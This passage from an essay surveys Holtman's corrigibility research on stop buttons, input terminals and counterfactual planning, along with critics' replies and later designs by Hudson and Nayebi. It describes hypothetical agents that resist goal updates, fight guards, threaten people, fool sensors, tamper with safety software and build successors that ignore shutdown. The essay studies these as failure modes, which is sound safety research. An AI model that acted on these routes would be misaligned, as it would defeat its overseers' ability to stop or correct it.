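The second main design in the paper is a new version of the agent with an input terminal. Holtman begins with an unsafe version, in which the planning world accurately represents the terminal. The reward in each step depends on the function the terminal is sending at that time. At the start, this function counts new paperclips, and the agent can either make 10 paperclips or upload a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000 in every step.

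The safer version has the same nodes, but Holtman reroutes the arrows from the terminal to the rewards. Every reward in the planning world now depends on the function that the terminal is sending at the moment of planning, and later signals have no effect. He also deletes the arrows from the terminal to the agent's decisions. The expected rewards, before discounting, are:

| Action | First step, both agents | Second step, unsafe agent | Second step, safer agent |
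|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | at most 10 | at most 10 |
| Upload the huge reward | 0 | 10^10000 | at most 10 |

The unsafe agent uploads the new function. If people guard the terminal, it will fight them even with only a 1 percent chance of winning, since 1 percent of 10^10000 is far more than it could get from making paperclips. The safer agent would gain nothing from the upload and would lose 10 paperclips in the first step, so it makes paperclips.

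People can still change the real agent's goal. After they upload a new function, the agent uses it to build its next planning world and works toward the new goal from then on.

Holtman notes that this agent behaves exactly like the 2020 one. It therefore has the same bureaucratic blindness and lobbies in the same middle range in the second toy world. The 2021 version is an improvement mainly because it is easier to check. The 2020 paper needed dense proofs to show that the terminal has no influence on the agent's expected reward, while a reader of the 2021 paper can see this from the arrows.

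The check relies on a formal definition of indifference. The agent is indifferent to a node X in the planning world if its expected utility stays the same whenever an arbitrary probability distribution replaces whatever normally determines X. There is also a simple visual test. A node is on a path to value if arrows lead from a decision, through that node, to a reward. If the agent's decisions can affect a node that is not on a path to value, the agent is indifferent to it.

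Counterfactual planning gives designers a general method. They draw a diagram of an accurate planning world, find every path to value that runs through the thing the agent should ignore, and delete or reroute arrows until no such path is left. The hard part is keeping the agent useful. Deleting all the rewards would make it indifferent to everything, but its behavior would then be unrelated to its goal.

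### Incentives that remain

The method removes direct incentives to control the button or the terminal. The agent may still have indirect incentives, because controlling them can be useful in other ways, and Holtman describes several. In the most serious case, a paperclip-making agent considers threatening to kill everyone who does not help it. The planning world contains models of people, and if these are accurate, threats may work better there once the agent has blocked access to the stop button. Blocking the button then becomes the first step of the best plan, even though the button does nothing in the planning world.

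This incentive disappears if people always reach the button first in the planning world. If the agent expects to get there first, its plan may raise expected utility above U_max, in which case the third interlock stops the agent before it acts. Otherwise, Holtman concedes, the agent has become unsafe.

One possible defense is to edit the planning world to give the people in it powerful weapons or allies, which would make the agent less willing to start a fight. But Holtman warns that this could make the agent with the input terminal more dangerous. In the second toy world, the threat of attack by people in the virtual future made the real agent lobby.

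The terminal is also at risk. The agent is indifferent to the signal but not to the hardware, which it could use for spare parts or turn into paperclips. Holtman would place the terminal far from the factory and give the agent a cheaper supply of parts and scrap metal nearby.

The agent might also tamper with its own computer to raise its paperclip count. Holtman would limit the count that the reward function accepts, so that tampering can never be worth more than some total B. He would set the penalty for entering the safety zone, an idea from his 2019 paper, at 200B. A plan with a 99 percent chance of escaping detection then gains at most B but incurs an average penalty of 2B. In case the agent finds an easy way to fool the sensors, he adds a decoy button, which offers a reward greater than B and sits in a less heavily protected zone. The agent should go for the decoy first, and pressing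 it triggers an interlock that does not exist in the planning world.

All these measures depend on the agent predicting their effects correctly. Holtman illustrated the problem in 2020 with a robot covered in pink polka dots. The agent has no data on how the sensors react to such a robot, and its learning system wrongly predicts that they will almost never detect it. The agent therefore paints one of its robots and sends it to tamper with the computer, which corrupts the safety software. Random exploratory actions could cause similar damage. Holtman concluded that no technique can reduce such risks to zero, so a powerful agent needs several independent safety mechanisms, and policymakers have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

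Sub-agents remain an unsolved problem, as they were in 2015. An agent builds a sub-agent to earn more reward in the planning world, where interlocks serve no purpose, so it has no reason to give the sub-agent one. The limit on expected utility provides some protection because it applies to the combined power of both agents. If expected utility in the planning world passes the limit early enough, the interlock stops the main agent before it finishes building the sub-agent. If expected utility passes the limit only after the sub-agent has started running, the main agent stops but the sub-agent continues.

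## How other researchers received the work, 2019 to 2026

When Holtman announced his 2019 paper on the Alignment Forum, a researcher who had recently co-written a paper on machine-learned optimizers doubted that correction terms would scale. Training a neural network on a reward function that includes a correction term does not guarantee that the network will pursue that function. Holtman replied that he would rather add the correction to the finished agent. This is easy for the agents in the corrigibility papers, which have an explicit reward function, but he did not know whether or how anyone could do it for a neural network. The other researcher thought this would first require a way to make the network's workings transparent, and that anyone who had one might as well apply corrigibility during training.

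### What the word promises

The two had also meant different things by "corrigibility". Holtman meant that people can change the agent's goal through a fixed procedure, such as a button press, without the agent interfering. The other researcher wanted an agent that keeps learning what people want and accepts their corrections as part of that learning.

By 2021 Holtman had come across so many meanings of "corrigibility" that he wrote a survey of them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, for example, had used the word in 2017 for an agent that actively helps people. Holtman pointed out that an agent could ask people useful questions about their goals and still resist every update to its own. He also described how it can be misleading to measure learning, as is common, by comparing the goal the agent has learned with the goal people actually have. If the agent manipulates people into wanting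 what it already pursues, the two goals match and the agent looks like an excellent learner.

Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, saw a link to Holtman's 2019 paper in the survey. He had not read it, but commented that he "would be very surprised" if it did what the abstract claimed. Alex Turner, who studies why AI agents seek power, agreed after reading about six pages. The abstract describes a safety layer that "adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents". Turner took this as a claim that Holtman could turn any powerful real-world agent, whatever its goal, into one that was still useful but would never try to prevent its own deactivation.

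Turner suspected that the paper proved a much narrower claim, that the agent is indifferent to the button press when the environment is known and the designer can identify the press in the agent's model of the world. To avoid this kind of confusion in his own papers, he writes "POWER" for the quantity he has defined mathematically and "power" for the everyday idea.

Holtman called Turner's narrower reading "broadly correct". He had proved six mathematical properties under stated conditions, and he thought it normal for a mathematical paper to use a word both formally and informally. He also accepted a weaker version of the abstract, in which the layer significantly increases the probability that an agent will not resist. He wrote that nobody could offer a guarantee with no remaining risk.

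Turner then asked how an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 from its off switch could tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman's agent stops at any press, whatever caused it. Holtman accepts an occasional needless stop because he does not trust a learned system to tell people from rocks in every emergency. This works well for a stop button but less well for the 2020 input terminal, where a false signal can give the agent a harmful new goal instead of just stopping it.

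Turner also doubted that people would survive testing an AGI. Holtman answered with methods from ordinary safety engineering, which he had practiced on physical systems. He would keep a paperclip-making agent inside its factory with several kinds of barrier, keep surprises out, and have overseers who are willing to use the kill switch. These measures could reduce the risk, but they don't broaden the six properties. Turner's objection is a fair criticism of the abstract, though it doesn't undermine the proof. Yudkowsky had also suggested that a corrigible agent needs something like humility about its own goals. Holtman did not attempt this and said he wouldn't know where to begin.

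### Finding the agent inside its own model

Commenting on a published conversation between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, a reader raised two problems with counterfactual planning. The first is that the agent's own computer is part of the world, so a world model learned from data may come to describe the computer too, somewhere among parameters that nobody can interpret. The reader expected that designers would be unable to find the part of the model that describes the computer, and so could not build the planner.

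Holtman replied that they don't need to find it. In his 2021 design, the prediction function L receives the current state and a possible action as separate inputs. The danger is that L learns to ignore the action. Suppose the factory agent has always built petrol cars. L could learn to infer the agent's next action from the state and predict ten petrol cars whichever action the planner evaluates. These predictions would fit all the past data but be useless for planning, because every action would appear to have the same result.

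Holtman would detect the fault by testing L on actions that the agent's software would not have chosen. A version of L that ignores the action will probably fail this test. L is also less likely to develop the fault if the agent sometimes acts at random while it gathers data.

This is a good answer for an agent built to Holtman's plan, in which the designer decides what goes into L and what the planner does with the result. But somebody has to try out actions the agent would normally avoid, which could be dangerous with a powerful machine. The answer also does not help with a neural network that learns to turn observations directly into actions, because such a network has no separate planning world for a designer to edit.

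The reader's second worry was that a plan might begin by releasing several hazards, perhaps biological or technological, that continue after an interlock stops the agent. Holtman replied that counterfactual planning is not meant to repair the damage when people press the stop button too late, and the reader accepted this.

The limitation is more serious than their exchange suggests. The button does nothing in the planning world, so the agent's planning does not account for what would happen if it had to abandon its plan halfway. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer a plan that people can interrupt safely over one that would be disastrous if interrupted. A designer would have to add that preference separately, as Holtman did in 2019 when his agent neglected the equipment it would need after the button was pressed.

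A more general doubt is whether consequentialist agents, which choose actions for their results, can be corrigible. In a list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky wrote that corrigibility is "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning". Holtman thought he might agree, depending on the definitions. He suggested that his own planner could be called non-consequentialist, because it chooses actions for their results in an edited world. Another reader expected that such agents would be unable to do anything new and impressive, or would still be dangerous if they could. Holtman's papers cannot settle this, since the agents in them only make cars and paperclips.

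### Does the penalty reward a press?

In 2023, a reader spent an hour or two on the 2019 paper, posted a summary and concluded that it "doesn't solve corrigibility". The objection concerned g_c, the penalty that gives the agent a reason to maintain the equipment it will need after the button is pressed. As the reader understood it, g_c makes shutting down after the press more rewarding, but Holtman had not changed the correction term to match, so the agent would gain by getting the button pressed.

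Holtman replied that g_c creates no such incentive. If it did, the agent in his simulation would have lobbied for an earlier press, and the proof would have failed.

His definitions support him, because the correction term f_c includes the penalty. Suppose the electric-car equipment has already broken down and two steps are left. If nobody presses the button, in each step the agent earns 20 points for petrol cars and loses 10,000 to the penalty, for a total of −9,980 + 0.9 × (−9,980) = −18,962. If somebody presses it, the agent cannot earn anything under R_S, so the correction is −18,962 − 0. The total is again −18,962, so the agent cannot escape the penalty by having the button pressed.

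The objection would have been correct if Holtman had left g_c out of the correction term, as the reader believed. The correction would then have been 38, and the agent could have gone from −18,962 to 38 by getting someone to press the button.

The reader had also complained that the agent has no incentive to preserve the shutdown mechanism. Holtman answered that g_c was meant to protect only the equipment the agent needs after the button is pressed, not the button itself. He relies on making the button difficult to tamper with.

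### The successor that ignores the button

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2024) suggested a different design, which combines two sub-agents that can each veto what the whole agent does. One pursues the normal goal as if nobody will press the button, and the other pursues the shutdown goal as if somebody certainly will. The second sub-agent is there mainly to veto any successor that would pursue only the normal goal. Like Holtman's later work, the design uses the "do" operator. Johnswentworth said the proposal did not yet aim to solve even the whole shutdown problem.

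In the discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a commenter said Holtman had solved the problem in 2019 and asked whether johnswentworth knew this. Johnswentworth did not know the paper, and after about an hour with it he wrote that "it basically doesn't work". He thought Holtman's use of many time steps made every proof depend on recursive definitions without adding any useful mechanism. He considered it very unrealistic to assume that the agent can observe everything at every step. He also disliked that Holtman added a patch for each new failure, because a design built that way would probably fail in the next situation nobody had thought of.

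The commenter defended the paper for its proofs and for a simulator that makes the results testable. The extra steps are useful because they let Holtman show an agent lobbying for more time and exposed the division by zero in the 2015 formula. The complaint about full observation applies to the 2019 paper, but Holtman's 2021 paper also covers agents that can observe only part of their world. Holtman largely agrees with the complaint about clarity. He tells people to start with the 2021 paper and suggests they may not need to read the 2019 one.

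The most important criticism was that the agent would build successors that resist shutdown. The commenter pointed to a simulation in which it does not, and offered to program any counterexample that johnswentworth could describe. johnswentworth described one in which the agent must first build one of two machines and then has no more choices. One machine makes petrol cars forever, and the other switches from petrol to electric cars when someone presses the button. He was confident that an agent without g_c would prefer the machine that ignores the button, and less confident that an agent with g_c would do the same.

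The case is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that either machine makes ten cars per step, as in Holtman's factory, and that someone presses the button with two steps left. From that point on, the agent's rewards are:

| | Machine that ignores the button | Machine that obeys it |
|---|---|---|
| Earned under R_S | −38 | 19 |
| Correction without g_c | 38 − (−38) = 76 | 19 − 19 = 0 |
| Total without g_c | 38 | 19 |
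| Correction with g_c | −18,962 − (−38) = −18,924 | 19 − 19 = 0 |
| Total with g_c | −18,962 | 19 |

Without g_c, the agent builds the machine that ignores the button, as johnswentworth predicted, whereas the commenter had thought it would be indifferent. With g_c, the agent builds the obedient machine, because the machine that ignores the button leaves V(R_S) below the threshold of 5 and incurs the penalty in both steps.

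The 2023 objection was wrong about the correction term, but in this example g_c does give the agent an incentive to get the button pressed. Before the press, the obedient machine is also making petrol cars that the agent can't stop. One step before the press, V(R_S) is −20 + 0.9 × 19 = −2.9, which is below the threshold, so the agent incurs the 10,000-point penalty in that step. If it could bring the press forward by a step, it would gain almost that much.

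This does not contradict Holtman's proof, which shows only that the agent acts like an R'_N agent before the press. An R'_N agent would also want the press, because the press changes the machine. The problem disappears if the agent can still switch the machine to electric cars itself, since V(R_S) then stays above the threshold. Holtman expected capable agents to keep that kind of control over their sub-agents because it would be useful to them. In johnswentworth's example the agent cannot keep that control, and the patch for one failure causes another, much as he had complained.

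### "Mostly solved"

In comments on an essay contest about corrigibility, Holtman divided the subject into a technical problem and a policy problem. The technical problem is to invent methods that make AI more corrigible. He considers it "mostly solved by now, even for AGI". The policy problem is to force the people who deploy AI to use those methods, even if it costs them money and even if they are careless or have strange ideologies. He considers this the big open problem.

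Holtman cited as technical evidence his own papers, Armstrong's and several others that use mathematics to construct corrigible agents. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the results of its actions and uses the predictions to plan. He argued that most learning of this kind already produces something close to his 2021 agent with an input terminal. He estimated that making current systems corrigible by the 2015 definition takes little or no extra engineering.

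The evidence in Holtman's own three papers consists of proofs and toy simulations, with no neural network training. The papers show that the mathematical problem has solutions under certain conditions. His confidence about AGI also depends on his predictions that developers will keep using methods that learn a model of the world and that regulators will ban some dangerous designs outright. He acknowledges that both optimists and pessimists can only speculate until an AGI exists. He has also said that whether corrigibility is solved depends on the kind of corrigibility and on what counts as solved, and that he might agree with people who consider some kinds unsolved.

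In 2019 Holtman partly blamed the 2015 design's failure on its model of the agent, but he now thinks this mattered little compared with the design's use of a conditional probability.

By 2023, some people on the forum were calling the 2019 paper "Holtman's neglected result". Holtman was amused, and he didn't entirely blame people for neglecting a paper so full of dense mathematics. He was more upset about the neglect of his two later papers, which he had written to be easier to follow. By then he was busy with European AI policy and had no time for the forum's latest debates.

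Holtman had other explanations for the neglect. He wrote that many people in the field believe nobody knows how to build a corrigible agent, and that when he asks why, they usually cite the Machine Intelligence Research Institute without having read its technical papers. He also noted that a critic can break any design by inventing a suitable environment, and so can always leave a discussion convinced that the real problem remains. But Holtman's own work advanced through inventing such environments. He invented the Weasel and the Cat to find out what his proof had to assume, and johnswentworth's two machines reveal a condition that the agent's good behavior toward successors depends on.

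### Two later constructions

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The paper's agent scores each action by the reward it would predict if it could prevent updates to its goal without giving up any reward. Suppose an agent can make 100 paperclips, or spend some of its time barricading the update terminal and make 90. The barricade adds nothing if the agent can already prevent updates, so under this scoring it makes the 100 paperclips.

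Hudson's idea is close to Holtman's 2021 planning world, where later signals from the terminal have no effect, but Hudson puts the counterfactual in the agent's goal instead of the model it plans with. Both agents have to predict what happens if people's updates fail, and this gave Holtman's agent an incentive to lobby in his second toy world. Hudson's agent could have a similar incentive if it predicts how people would react to a failed update.

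Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does not use indifference. The agent has five separate utility functions, or "heads", in order of priority:

1. deferring to people
2. preserving their access to the off switch
3. telling the truth
4. having a low impact on the world
5. doing its task

The task reward has an upper limit, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower head can make up for a loss on a higher one. If the task is worth at most 1 point and any failure to defer loses at least 5, disobeying always lowers the total score. Holtman's Cat could always offer enough cars to outweigh the penalty for changing the reward function, because nothing limited their number.

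The second head also gives the agent a positive reason to keep the off switch accessible, whereas Holtman's 2019 agent would disable its button for a one percent gain in production. The fourth head extends attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Holtman's g_c is related to this method.

Nayebi proved that the agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of a version of the off-switch game where the players may not observe everything. In this game, a machine can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. In the original version, the machine waits because it is unsure what the person wants. Holtman had criticized that approach because the machine becomes less corrigible as it learns more. Nayebi's agent does not need to stay uncertain, because it has deference as a separate goal.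 Further results cover many steps and allow for approximation errors in the heads.

The 2015 objection to penalties still applies. An agent that ranks deference first may look for actions that fit its definition of deference but that people would not recognize as deference, so the guarantee depends on getting the definitions right. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent is still safe once an attacker has modified it, although the check becomes tractable over a limited number of steps. This is related to a question Holtman left open in 2019, which is how an agent could fail gracefully after an attack.
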